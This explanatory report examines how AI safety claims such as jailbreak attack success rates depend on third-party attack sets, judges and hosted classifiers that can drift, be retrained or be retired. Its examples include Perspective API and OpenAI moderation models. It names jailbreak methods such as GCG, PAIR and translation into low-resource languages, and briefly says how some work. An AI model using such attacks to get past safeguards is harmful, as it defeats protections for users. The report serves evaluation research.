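# Provenance and version pinning for third-party datasets and classifiers in AI safety claims

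## What does a safety claim borrow from third parties?

A safety claim is a statement about an AI model's safety that rests on test results, for instance that the model gives harmful answers to fewer than 5% of dangerous requests. The organisation making the claim rarely builds the whole test. It typically takes the requests from a public collection, uses a classifier trained by another company or a university to decide which answers were harmful, and runs everything on open-source software. These are all artifacts, meaning any dataset, model, prompt, program or log that a result depends on. Their owners can change or remove them after the result is published.

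Provenance is the record of where an artifact came from, who made it and what they did to it. A pin is an instruction to use one exact version of an artifact. Software engineers have long relied on both, but these practices are new in AI testing. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from NIST, the US standards agency, describes consistent practices for the validity, transparency and reproducibility of AI evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

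A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety claims supply part of that evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the format to the British nuclear industry in 1965. AI developers are still adopting it, and OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026).

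### One claim and its parts

In an invented example, a developer claims that "the model gave harmful answers to 3% of 400 attack prompts", or 12 prompts. To get this result, the developer first chose an attack set, a collection of prompts meant to make a model give harmful answers. A set of 400 is realistic, since the public attack set from *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) has 400 text requests, plus 110 that involve images. Attack code may then have turned each prompt into a jailbreak by rewording it or adding text to get past the model's refusals.

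The developer sent the prompts to one snapshot of the model, meaning a fixed, named version. Decoding settings controlled how random its word choices were (the temperature) and how long an answer could run. The answers then went to a judge, which is any classifier or language model that scores outputs in a test. A judge consists of weights (the numbers it learned in training), often a written prompt explaining what counts as harmful, and a threshold at which a score becomes a "yes". The developer ran these steps with an evaluation library, which is software that loads test items, runs the model, calls the judge and computes the score. A small amount of the developer's own analysis code then produced the printed figure.

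| Part of the test | Where it usually comes from | How the tester holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack prompts | Outside: a public attack set | File, or a fresh download at each run |
| Attack code | Outside: code released with a research paper, often adapted | File |
| Model snapshot | The developer; outside for anyone else who tests the model | File for the developer, service for most others |
| Decoding settings | The developer, or the software's defaults | File |
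| Judge weights | Outside | File if the weights are public, otherwise service |
| Judge prompt and threshold | Outside: often copied from a paper | File |
| Evaluation library | Outside | File |
| Analysis code | The developer | File |

Safety claims borrow heavily from third parties, including for the definition of harm. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 academic papers that attack language models to test them. Five papers developed their own definition of harmfulness, while 53 reused somebody else's list of risk categories. Thirty-nine used a ready-made classifier to determine what counted as harmful, most often Llama Guard, a guard model that Meta built to screen the inputs or outputs of deployed systems. The review covers only academic work, and companies may do more in-house.

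The 3% is an attack success rate, the share of test requests for which the judge counts at least one answer as harmful. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write it in essentially this form:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{for some } t \le K:\ J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of requests (400), $q_i$ is one request, $y_{it}$ is the model's answer to it on attempt $t$, and $J$ is the judge, which returns 1 for harmful and 0 otherwise. The invented claim omits $K$, the number of attempts per request, which can greatly change the result. If each answer to some request has an independent 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer is $1-(1-0.01)^K$, which is 1% for one attempt and about 60% for ninety. Nguyen and colleagues saw this effect when they put 50 harmful requests to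 Llama 2, an older open model from Meta, without any attack. Their language-model judge found no successes with one answer per request, but a 50% success rate with 100.

That experiment ran at a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running open models. A third party can therefore choose the decoding settings too. These settings include the permitted length of an answer, which Mazeika and colleagues found could change the attack success rate by up to 30% under a judge that only looks for set phrases.

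### Files, services and live sources

For someone who wants to check the 3% a year later, who made a part matters less than whether a copy of it exists.

Most of the parts are files, so a tester can copy them. This includes the 400 prompts, the attack code, the library and any judge with public weights. The copy stays the same whatever happens to the original. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. If a developer publishes the hash of the prompt file, readers can check that their copy matches the developer's.

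Files cause trouble when a test downloads them again through an alias, a name such as "latest" or "main" whose content can change. This can easily happen in Inspect, an evaluation library from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to UK AISI's *Datasets*, a page of its documentation, Inspect can read test items from a local file, Amazon's cloud storage or Hugging Face, a website that hosts public datasets and models. The page's Hugging Face example loads a dataset by name without specifying a version. Users can pin a version by passing an extra parameter to the loader, but the example doesn't require this.

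Some convenience features make a safety claim more dependent on third parties. Inspect numbers items in order from 1 when they have no identifiers. If the owner of an attack set deletes item 40, every later prompt gets a new number, and last year's stored scores no longer match those prompts. Some Hugging Face datasets also run Python code to locate their files, so they depend on that code too.

When the judge is a hosted model, the developer sends each answer to another company's servers and gets a verdict back, but has no copy of the model to keep. Google's Perspective API, a toxicity classifier that researchers used for years only through its interface, works this way. A snapshot name helps, but the developer still has to trust the provider that the model behind the name has not changed.

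Even honest providers may serve the same model differently. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, warns that a model's capabilities may differ materially between providers, for example because they compress the weights. It adds that outputs vary even at temperature zero, partly because of how servers batch requests. The guidance is mainly about capability tests and excludes attack testing, but attack tests run on the same servers, so the same variation can affect them.

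A tester can download Llama Guard as a file or call it as a service through a hosting company. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) estimates that calling Llama Guard and one of the tested models through a host changes the attack success rate by 1% to 3% at most. That effect is small if an attack works half the time, but it could be as large as the reported rate if a safety claim reports 3%. Fewer verdicts would probably flip in the second case, though, if nearly every answer is a plain refusal.

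Live web sources offer the least control. Suppose some of the 400 prompts ask the model to look up a web page and act on what it finds. Neither the developer nor the owner of the attack set controls that page, and it may change within hours. The tester can save what the model retrieved, but cannot recreate the web as it was for a later model to search.

### Revision, drift and withdrawal

An announced revision is a change that the owner discloses. Suppose the owner of the attack set removes ten near-duplicates and releases version 1.1 with a note. The rate becomes 12 out of 390, or 3.1%, if none of the ten was among the developer's twelve hits, and 2 out of 390, or 0.5%, if all ten were. Readers can account for either change as long as version 1.0 stays available and the developer stated which version it used.

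Silent drift is an unannounced change in an artifact's behaviour or content. *JailbreakBench* (2024) introduced a public benchmark that archives attack prompts, intended to give later researchers a stable basis for comparison. After the release, the prompts stayed fixed but the models changed, and the success rate of GCG, an attack that appends a machine-optimised string of characters to the request, dropped to about 5% on OpenAI's hosted GPT models. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* calls safety patches only the "likely" cause, since outsiders could observe the drop but could not inspect what caused it. Here the drift probably made the models safer. A hosted judge can drift in the same way, which changes the score even when the tested model has not changed.

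Withdrawal means that the owner removes the artifact by deleting a repository or shutting down a service. Existing copies of a file remain usable. But if the judge behind the 3% figure was a hosted model and its provider retires it, nobody can rerun it on any of the 400 answers.

### Recomputing, rescoring and rerunning

People who say they "reproduced" a result may have done any of three different things. The easiest is to recompute the result from stored scores. A checker counts the yeses among the 400 recorded verdicts and divides by 400. This requires neither the model nor the judge and should return exactly 3%. If it doesn't, the fault is in the analysis code or the records.

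Rescoring means running a judge again on stored model outputs. Because the answers stay fixed, any change in the rate comes from the judge, its prompt or its threshold. Wan and colleagues rescored the same 520 answers from Llama 3 with eight judges and got rates from 1.9% to 7.7%, so a 3% rate reported with one judge might have been below 2% or above 7% with another. The threshold had a similar effect in their data. One judge graded answers from 1 to 5, and the rate was 4.6% with a cutoff of 3 but 1.3% when only the top grade counted. Results can also vary when the judge is unchanged. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* notes that the hosted GPT-4 judge gave varying results despite a fixed random seed.

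Rerunning the whole test means sending the prompts to the model again and judging the new answers. This tests every part at once, so a match is impressive but a mismatch is hard to explain. Chance alone can produce a mismatch. If each of the 400 prompts had the same 3% probability of success, reruns would mostly produce between 6 and 19 hits even if nothing had changed. If the same twelve prompts succeeded every time, reruns would agree exactly. Only results stored prompt by prompt can show which is the case. *The Great Pretender* (2026), which studies randomness in the model's answers and in the judge together, cites earlier work by Fraser and colleagues that found that randomness and trivial differences in procedure caused surprising variance in safety scores.

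Attempts to reproduce the published success rates of attacks have had mixed results. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that its developers could not always reproduce them, and points to differences in models and settings. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had AI agents rebuild 30 attacks from the papers describing them. The resulting success rates differed from the published ones by only 0.26 percentage points on average, but this average can hide larger differences, because an attack that came out ten points too high cancels one that came out ten points too low.

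### Reproducibility and validity

Suppose the stored verdicts give 3%, the judge reproduces each verdict, and a rerun again produces twelve hits. The claim is then reproducible, but it may still be wrong about how often the model gives harmful answers. A test can return the same number every time and still lack validity, which is the extent to which it measures what it is supposed to measure.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, make the gap precise. They treat the judge as an imperfect stand-in for the true criterion, such as an expert's ruling on whether an answer breaks a stated policy. Let $\alpha$ be the true rate of harmful answers, with one answer per request. Let TPR be the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and FPR the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. The rate that the judge reports is, on average,

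$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Suppose a judge catches 80% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. If it flags 3% of all answers, the true rate of harmful answers is about 1.3%. If the judge instead misses half of the harmful answers and never flags a harmless one, the same 3% implies a true rate of 6%. (These error rates are invented, like the claim.) Pinning either judge also preserves its errors.

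Keyword matching is the clearest real example. The judge uses a list of refusal phrases and counts any answer containing none of them as a successful attack. Anyone can copy the list, and it cannot drift. Nguyen and colleagues used this judge to score an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Guarani, and it counted 144 of 150 cases as successes. When they read 50 of the final answers, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English and gave no help.

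Language-model judges can do better, but how much better is disputed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared such judges with human verdicts on 6,442 answers from adversarial tests and found the judges, on average, only slightly more reliable than a coin toss. Wan and colleagues found that reliability varied widely between judges. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with their human labels and 0 is chance agreement, their best judge, a GPT-4o prompt with explicit criteria, scored 0.81 and OpenAI's moderation classifier scored 0.21. One person made all the labels, so the exact scores warrant some caution, but with a spread this wide, an average over judges is a poor guide to any particular one.

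Reproducibility and validity can also conflict. A developer who replaces a poor judge with a better one gets a more accurate number, but cannot compare it with last year's 3% unless someone kept the old answers so that the new judge can rescore them.

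## What happens to results when a hosted classifier is retrained or shut down?

The owner of a hosted classifier can shut it down, or retrain it while researchers are still comparing scores from different years. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has retrained its toxicity classifier, Perspective API, and will shut it down on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw launched the service in 2017, and websites used it to moderate comments. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) attributes Perspective's spread in research partly to its being free, its quick responses and Google's name. It also spread because, once the main benchmarks used it, other researchers had a reason to use it too.

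### What Perspective API scores

A user sends the service some text and gets back numbers between 0 and 1 for attributes such as insult, threat and profanity. Researchers mostly use the toxicity attribute. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "likely to make you leave a discussion". This is a narrow idea of harm, so polite instructions for making a weapon would probably get a low score.

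*RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) used Perspective to test language models. The team took about 100,000 sentences from a collection of web text, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale, and split each into a prompt and a continuation. Researchers have a model continue each prompt 25 times, score the results with Perspective, and count any text with a toxicity score above 0.5 as toxic. The team also had at least 80 gigabytes of other text to score, far too much for human raters, and acknowledged that automated tools are imperfect and biased.

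In this test, Perspective's scores therefore determined which sentences entered the dataset and which prompts and model outputs counted as toxic.

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a Stanford benchmark known as HELM, includes the dataset among its tests, using 1,000 of the prompts and five continuations for each. Its main measure is the toxic fraction, the share of continuations that Perspective classifies as toxic. HELM's maintainers keep adding models, and in early 2023 they did not rescore the older ones. Each score in the ranking therefore came from whichever version of Perspective was running when that model was added.

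Even a single score is hard to interpret. *RealToxicityPrompts* treated it as the probability that a text is toxic. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw adjusted the scores to a set of texts that was half toxic, unlike any real collection. They also cite a finding that the service read only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit that Jigsaw's documentation omits. A long answer that turned abusive after that point could therefore receive a low toxicity score.

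### The same texts, scored again

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured how retraining had affected published results. They ran texts from earlier studies through Perspective again and compared the new scores with the original ones. They rescored the *RealToxicityPrompts* dataset in February 2023 and the stored outputs of HELM's models in April, as well as outputs from published work on making models less toxic.

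The number of toxic prompts in the dataset fell from 21,744, as scored before September 2020, to 11,676 after rescoring. Pozzobon and colleagues call this a 49% drop, and Hartmann and colleagues repeat the figure, but the drop is 46%. The error may come from rounding the new count down to 11,000. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 went the other way. The dataset was designed to have 25,000 full sentences in the top quarter of the toxicity scale, but after rescoring it had 5,228 there.

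Many of the biggest changes look like corrections. The old version gave 0.87 to the prompt "Semen Padang Football Club is an Indonesian professional football club", presumably because of its first word, and the new version gave it 0.01. "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02, while "They have made assloads of animated shorts" rose from 0.14 to 0.60. These are extreme cases, and the study did not compare the new scores with human ratings, so it doesn't show how much more accurate the service became overall. Perspective's developers described a new generation of the system in a 2022 paper, and that new system probably accounts for some of the change.

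In HELM, 13 of the 37 models got a different toxic fraction on toxic prompts, and 24 changed position in the ranking from least to most toxic.

| Model | Toxic fraction in HELM | After rescoring | Rank in HELM | After rescoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-curie-001 | 10.7% | 9.0% | 35 | 23 |
| OpenAI text-babbage-001 | 10.4% | 9.5% | 32 | 27 |
| OpenAI text-davinci-002 | 10.1% | 10.1% | 31 | 34 |
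| Microsoft TNLGv2 7B | 9.6% | 9.6% | 30 | 32 |
| Anthropic stanford-online-all-v4-s3 | 9.3% | 9.5% | 26 | 31 |

More ranks than scores changed because a model's rank can fall even if its own score stays the same. Text-davinci-002 stayed at 10.1% but fell three places as other models moved ahead of it.

The jump from 35th to 23rd took a change of only 1.7 percentage points because a dozen models had nearly the same score. The least toxic models hardly moved, but for someone choosing between two models in the crowded part of the table, the order was close to meaningless. Small changes also matter when a safety claim includes a threshold. The claim "Less than 10% of outputs are toxic" was false of text-curie-001 with the scores in HELM and true after rescoring, although the model's outputs were the same.

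HELM had been running for only about six months at that point. The most recently added models kept their scores, which fits the explanation that older entries were scored with an older version of Perspective.

Rescoring also changed a published result for UDDIA, a method that makes a model less toxic by adjusting its output during generation. Its main score was expected maximum toxicity, which is the toxicity of the worst of 25 continuations for each prompt, averaged over prompts. The published figure was 33.2%, but rescoring the same outputs months after a major conference had accepted the paper gave 23.6%. Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement from Perspective that explained the difference.

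UDDIA's developers copied the scores of competing methods from a 2021 paper, so those scores came from an older version of Perspective. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the methods together, UDDIA was more toxic relative to the others than in the original comparison. Rescoring UDDIA alone and keeping the old scores for the other methods would have shown a 29% reduction in UDDIA's toxicity, even though the method had not changed.

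### Old labels on prompts, new scores on outputs

Most researchers who used the dataset made a subtler version of this mistake. They downloaded the prompts with their 2020 scores, tested a new model and had the current version of Perspective score only the outputs. The prompts haven't changed, but researchers report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts, and they use the old scores to decide which group each prompt belongs to.

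After the retraining, the toxic group still contained thousands of prompts that the current version of the classifier rated as harmless, like the one about the football club. Models tend to continue harmless prompts harmlessly, so these prompts lowered the group's toxicity rate. This made the model seem less likely to respond to toxic prompts with toxic text than it really was.

Pozzobon and colleagues separated the two effects by rescoring the outputs first and the prompts afterwards. For Luminous-supreme, a model from the German company Aleph Alpha, new scores for the outputs left the toxic fraction on toxic prompts at 8.5%. New scores for the prompts as well raised it to 11.7%, more than a third higher. The rate on non-toxic prompts also rose, from 2.7% to 3.0%. Both rates can rise at once because the prompts that switch groups are mild for the toxic group but rougher than average for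 the non-toxic one. (Doctors know the same effect from cancer staging, where moving borderline patients to a more severe stage improves average survival in both stages.)

All scores in a comparison should come from the same classifier version, and so should the labels that sort the test items. Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to publish model outputs along with their scores and the date of scoring, and to assume that any result without published outputs is out of date. They ask benchmark maintainers to rescore a fixed set of texts when adding a model, and to rescore the older models if the set's scores have changed.

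They also ask providers to number their versions and announce changes. Jigsaw had an announcement group for Perspective but told its members that it could not cover every update. Wikimedia did better with ORES, a service that estimates whether an edit to Wikipedia is damaging, by including the model's version number in every response. *New models coming to ORES* (2016), which announced a retrained version, gives an example in which the same edit's estimated chance of being damaging fell from 29% to 18% between versions 0.1.1 and 0.1.2. A version number doesn't bring the old model back, but it lets users see that two scores came from different models.

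### What disappears with Perspective API

In *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw attributes the shutdown of Perspective to advances in AI, lower demand for a standalone toxicity tool, and a change in its mission. It offers no direct help with moving to another service. After the shutdown, nobody will be able to repeat the 2023 study or check any earlier Perspective score by running the text again.

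Hartmann and colleagues searched three databases for research that depended on the service and found 241 papers that used or studied it.

| Role of Perspective API | Papers |
|---|---|
| Baseline for research on toxicity and hate-speech classifiers | 83 |
| Scoring text in tests of language models | 61 |
| Measuring online discussion in social science | 50 |
| Filtering the training data of language models | 29 |
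| Subject of a critique | 18 |

One person sorted the papers by hand. A language model used as a check assigned the same role in 80% of cases, so the boundaries between the categories are somewhat imprecise. The search also missed twelve of the 241 papers, which Hartmann and colleagues found by following citations.

Some developers used Perspective both to filter a model's training data and to grade the finished model. Perspective flags African-American English as toxic too often, so filtering with it removes much of that dialect from the training data, and the model may then handle the dialect badly. Testing the model with Perspective won't reveal this problem, because the same error affects the test scores. Rescoring the model's outputs with an independent classifier could reveal it, if someone kept those outputs.

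Before the shutdown, Hartmann and colleagues ran 77 public datasets, including *RealToxicityPrompts*, through Perspective and released the scores. The archive covers 5,897,618 text snippets, or 96% of those they submitted. Most of the failures were in languages that Perspective does not support. They scored the text between 22 May and 28 August 2026 and recorded the time of each query because the service does not report a version number.

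Researchers can use the archive to recompute results that depend on these scores, and the developers of a new classifier can run it on the same texts to see where it disagrees with Perspective. The archive also adds a third set of scores for *RealToxicityPrompts*, after those from 2020 and 2023. Researchers could use it to measure how far the service drifted in its last three years, which Hartmann and colleagues do not do.

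Once a hosted classifier is shut down, it can't score anything new. If a developer releases a model in 2027, nobody will be able to place it in the old HELM toxicity ranking, because Perspective, the classifier used for that ranking, will no longer exist. One could train an imitation of Perspective on the archived scores, but it would be a new classifier with its own errors.

The archive also cannot recover the versions behind older papers. It records how Perspective behaved in the summer of 2026, and may cover several versions, since Jigsaw could have retrained the service during those three months without anyone outside knowing. The archive contains only scores and identifiers, partly to respect the licences of the original datasets. Users have to fetch the texts themselves, and some social media posts may no longer be available.

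Hartmann and colleagues conclude that researchers should own the tools they measure with, and they set out ten requirements. Five are technical:

- Give every release a version that papers can cite, and record which one produced each result.
- State what the tool measures and where it stops being valid.
- Let it take account of who is speaking, to whom, and what came before.
- Make its scores reflect how far human raters agree.
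- Test and report each language separately.

The other five concern governance:

- Keep the tool independent of any company and of the systems it grades.
- Open its weights, training data and labelling instructions to outside inspection.
- Define toxicity together with the communities most affected by it.
- Have outsiders audit it continuously, and publish what changes as a result.
- Spread the funding, so that no single funder's exit can end it.

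Only some of these relate to drift and withdrawal. Versioning would have exposed the retraining, and independence and shared funding would have made a sudden shutdown less likely. Most of the others are about validity.

Hartmann and colleagues don't estimate what such a tool would cost, and they name funding as one of the main obstacles. A company can also hand over a service instead of closing it, as Meta did in 2022 when it gave Dynabench, a platform it had started for testing AI models, to the non-profit MLCommons. Hartmann and colleagues ask Jigsaw to release Perspective's model versions and labelling guidelines, which anyone could then keep even without the hosted service.

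### OpenAI's moderation models

OpenAI's free moderation service is an obvious replacement for Perspective. It returns an overall flag and, for each of thirteen categories such as harassment and violence, a yes or no and a score between 0 and 1. OpenAI warns in its guide that it plans to upgrade the underlying model continuously, and that policies based on the category scores "may need recalibration over time".

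The warning matters most to people who set their own thresholds. Suppose a tester counts an answer as harmful when its violence score exceeds 0.4. If an upgrade lowers the typical score of a borderline answer from 0.45 to 0.35, the tester will count fewer harmful answers even though the answers are the same. Testers who use OpenAI's yes-or-no flags don't have to choose a threshold, but an upgrade can change the flags too.

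In May 2026, OpenAI's *omni-moderation* page listed an alias, "omni-moderation-latest", and one dated snapshot, omni-moderation-2024-09-26. Hartmann and colleagues are therefore a little harsh in criticising OpenAI's moderation service for offering only the alias. Because the page listed no other snapshot, a test that called the alias at that time was probably using the same model as a test that named the snapshot. At the next upgrade, only the test that calls the alias will switch to the new model. All the code examples in OpenAI's guide use the alias, so people who copy them will get whatever model is current.

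It is also unclear how well the snapshot judges the longer, more elaborate answers of 2026 models. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports accuracy tests from the model's release in September 2024, which do not cover later datasets or models. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the results range from 0.64 for threatening harassment to 0.95 for sexual content.

A pin also works only for as long as the provider runs the model. Users could call OpenAI's earlier text-only moderation models by version number (text-moderation-007) or by the aliases "stable" and "latest". According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company announced their retirement on 28 April 2025 and shut down all three on 27 October 2025, so users who had pinned version 007 lost access on the same day as those who used an alias.

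### When the judge is a retired language model

The same has happened to judges that researchers built on OpenAI's general-purpose models. In 2021, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans released TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions, with a judge called GPT-judge. They made the judge by fine-tuning GPT-3 (training it further) on examples of true and false answers. OpenAI kept the fine-tuned weights on its own servers, so GPT-judge became unusable when the company retired the original GPT-3 models in January 2024.

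The questions and training examples are still public, so anyone can train a replacement. But the replacement needs a different base model and may disagree with GPT-judge on some answers. Researchers can measure how often the two disagree only if someone saved GPT-judge's verdicts.

Rebuilding the judge on OpenAI's next generation of base models would only have postponed the problem. OpenAI scheduled two of these, babbage-002 and davinci-002, for shutdown on 28 September 2026, and fine-tuned versions of them for 23 October. OpenAI is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform, the easiest way to build a judge like this on its servers. From 6 January 2027, even existing customers can't use it to train new models.

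Many newer judges consist of a written prompt and a hosted model, with no fine-tuning, and those models are now being shut down as well. On 14 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut down the remaining snapshots of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. The most reliable judge in Wan and colleagues' comparison of eight was a GPT-4o prompt. After the shutdown, nobody will be able to run that prompt on GPT-4o through OpenAI's standard service. OpenAI says some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but an outsider checking someone else's safety claim is unlikely to pay for that.

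OpenAI recommends a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, as the replacement. Running the old prompt on it creates a different judge. That judge may well be better, but a tester can't assume that its rates are comparable with the old judge's.

### Why providers upgrade and retire models

Providers have good reasons to retrain classifiers. People invent new slurs and coded insults, and a moderation tool that isn't retrained to detect them lets more abuse through every year. Retraining can also reduce bias. An early version of Perspective rated "I am a gay man" as toxic, and Jigsaw published this failure and held a public competition to reduce such errors. OpenAI reports that training an earlier moderation model on 69,000 extra synthetic examples raised its accuracy on hateful content from 0.42 to 0.55, on the same scale as above. Its latest update also improved accuracy across forty languages. Most users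 of these services run websites and apps and want the best classifier available today, so a researcher who wants the 2020 version is unusual.

A provider could upgrade the default and still keep the dated versions available, so switching old versions off needs a separate justification. OpenAI's stated reasons are that it releases safer and more capable models, that use of the old ones declines, and that a shorter list makes it easier for developers to choose. Running a model that few people call also ties up hardware. These are sensible commercial reasons, but they leave a provider with little incentive to keep a judge model running for somebody who sends it 400 answers once a year to check an old result.

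OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance concerns require it to move faster. Preview models may get only two weeks. In practice, notice has varied considerably for models that people have used, or could have used, as judges.

| Hosted models | Announced | Shutdown | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-moderation family | 28 April 2025 | 27 October 2025 | 6 months |
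| babbage-002 and davinci-002 | 26 September 2025 | 28 September 2026 | 12 months |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) and the first GPT-4o snapshot | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 6 months |
| Remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months |

The three months' notice in the last row looks shorter than the policy allows. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 seem to be generally available models, which should get six months' notice, and OpenAI gives no reason for the shorter period. A tester who relied on the six-month promise has half the expected time to act.

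In that time, a tester can run the old judge and its replacement on the same stored answers and keep both sets of verdicts. OpenAI similarly advises customers with ordinary software to send representative requests to both models and compare the results before switching. Last year's rate and this year's are still roughly comparable if the two judges disagree on 2 answers out of 400, but may not be if they disagree on 40. The saved verdicts will show which answers caused the difference. After 14 January, testers can compare the judges only on answers that the old one has already scored.

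## How far does a change of judge move a safety score?

A model's safety score can change when testers replace a retired judge or when the judge changes without notice, even if the model stays the same. The size of the change depends on how often each judge is wrong and how often the model actually gives harmful answers. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored texts with Perspective, the scores changed, but they had no human labels to show which errors caused the change. Several later studies have such labels.

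### The arithmetic of a judge change

By the formula from Chouldechova and colleagues, if the true rate of harmful answers is $\alpha$, a judge with true positive rate TPR and false positive rate FPR reports, on average,

$$p = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of prompts, and the judge catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless answers. The reported rate is 0.9 × 10% + 0.02 × 90%, or 10.8%. If a new version of the judge still catches 90% but wrongly flags 10% of the harmless answers, the reported rate for the same answers rises to 18%. On 400 prompts, the number of reported successful attacks rises from about 43 to 72.

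| True harmful rate | Reported with FPR of 2% | Reported with FPR of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 10.8% |
| 10% | 10.8% | 18.0% |
| 50% | 46.0% | 50.0% |

This change moves a safer model's score further, because a safer model gives more harmless answers that the judge can wrongly label harmful. With the new version of the judge, even a model that never gave a harmful answer would fail a 5% limit.

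Real judges can differ by much more. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compared a keyword judge with GPT-4 on 100 answers labelled by three experts. Both judges missed 13.2% of the harmful answers, but GPT-4 wrongly flagged 4.8% of the harmless ones and the keyword judge 53.2%. At those error rates, if 10% of a model's answers were harmful, GPT-4 would flag 13% of all its answers and the keyword judge 57%.

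These error rates apply to single answers. If a test allows several attempts per request and counts any flagged answer as a success, the chance of a false success grows with each attempt. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a 1% false positive rate would count about 40% of requests as successes after 50 attempts each, even if every answer was harmless. This assumes that the judge's errors are independent.

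### Why correcting the score is hard

A tester who knows the judge's error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

$$\alpha = \frac{p - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

In the example, (18 − 10) / (90 − 10) recovers the true rate of 10%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening. Testers estimate the two error rates by having people label a sample of answers.

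The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless answers equally often. A small J magnifies any mistake in the estimated error rates. At a true rate of 10%, misjudging the false positive rate by one percentage point shifts the corrected rate by about one point if J is 0.88, but by three points if J is 0.3.

Studies can find very different error rates for the same judge. The GPT-4 judge above was the June 2023 snapshot, which *JailbreakBench* also tested, on 300 labelled items. It found a false positive rate of 10.0%, against 4.8% in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness*. If this judge labels 8% of a new model's answers harmful, the error rates from *Fragility* give a corrected rate of 3.9%, while those from *JailbreakBench* give −2.5%, which is impossible. Chance may explain part of the gap, since the 4.8% comes from only three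 mistakes on 62 harmless answers. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which checks whether recommended titles exist in a catalogue, had the same problem. For one catalogue, it had only three labelled examples of missing titles, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

More labels reduce random error, but the correction also fails if the judge's error rates differ between attacks or models. Suppose the true success rate is 10% for attack A and 6% for attack B. The judge catches 90% of harmful answers in both cases, but wrongly flags 2% of the harmless answers to A and 10% of those to B. It reports success rates of 10.8% for A and 14.8% for B, so the weaker attack looks stronger. A tester who corrects B's score using the error rates measured on A gets 14.5%, more than twice the true 6%.

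*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this happening with real data, though on exam questions rather than safety tests. Judges marked answers from two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In biology, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates produced a biology case in which the worse model came out confidently ahead. In Fiedler's simulations, a shared correction sometimes left the comparison further from the truth than the raw scores did.

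The remedy is to measure the judge's error rates separately for each model, which takes more human labels. Fiedler also tested PPI++, which starts from the human labels for each model and refines the estimate with the judge's verdicts. It performed better when the judge was weak, but it generally needs labelled answers from every model too.

### Eight attacks and three ways of judging them

Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three open models (Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B), using 50 requests from AdvBench, a public attack set. They judged the results in three ways: by keyword matching, with a fine-tuned classifier, and with Qwen3-30B following the written criteria of StrongREJECT, a published judge. Averaged over the three models, the attack success rates were:

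| Attack | Keywords | Fine-tuned classifier | Qwen3 with StrongREJECT criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| PAP | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| In-context attack | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |

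The low-resource language attack ranks first under two of the procedures and last under the third. No simple adjustment would reconcile the columns, because the classifier counts far more successes than Qwen3 for that attack but none for DeepInception, which has a success rate of more than a third under Qwen3.

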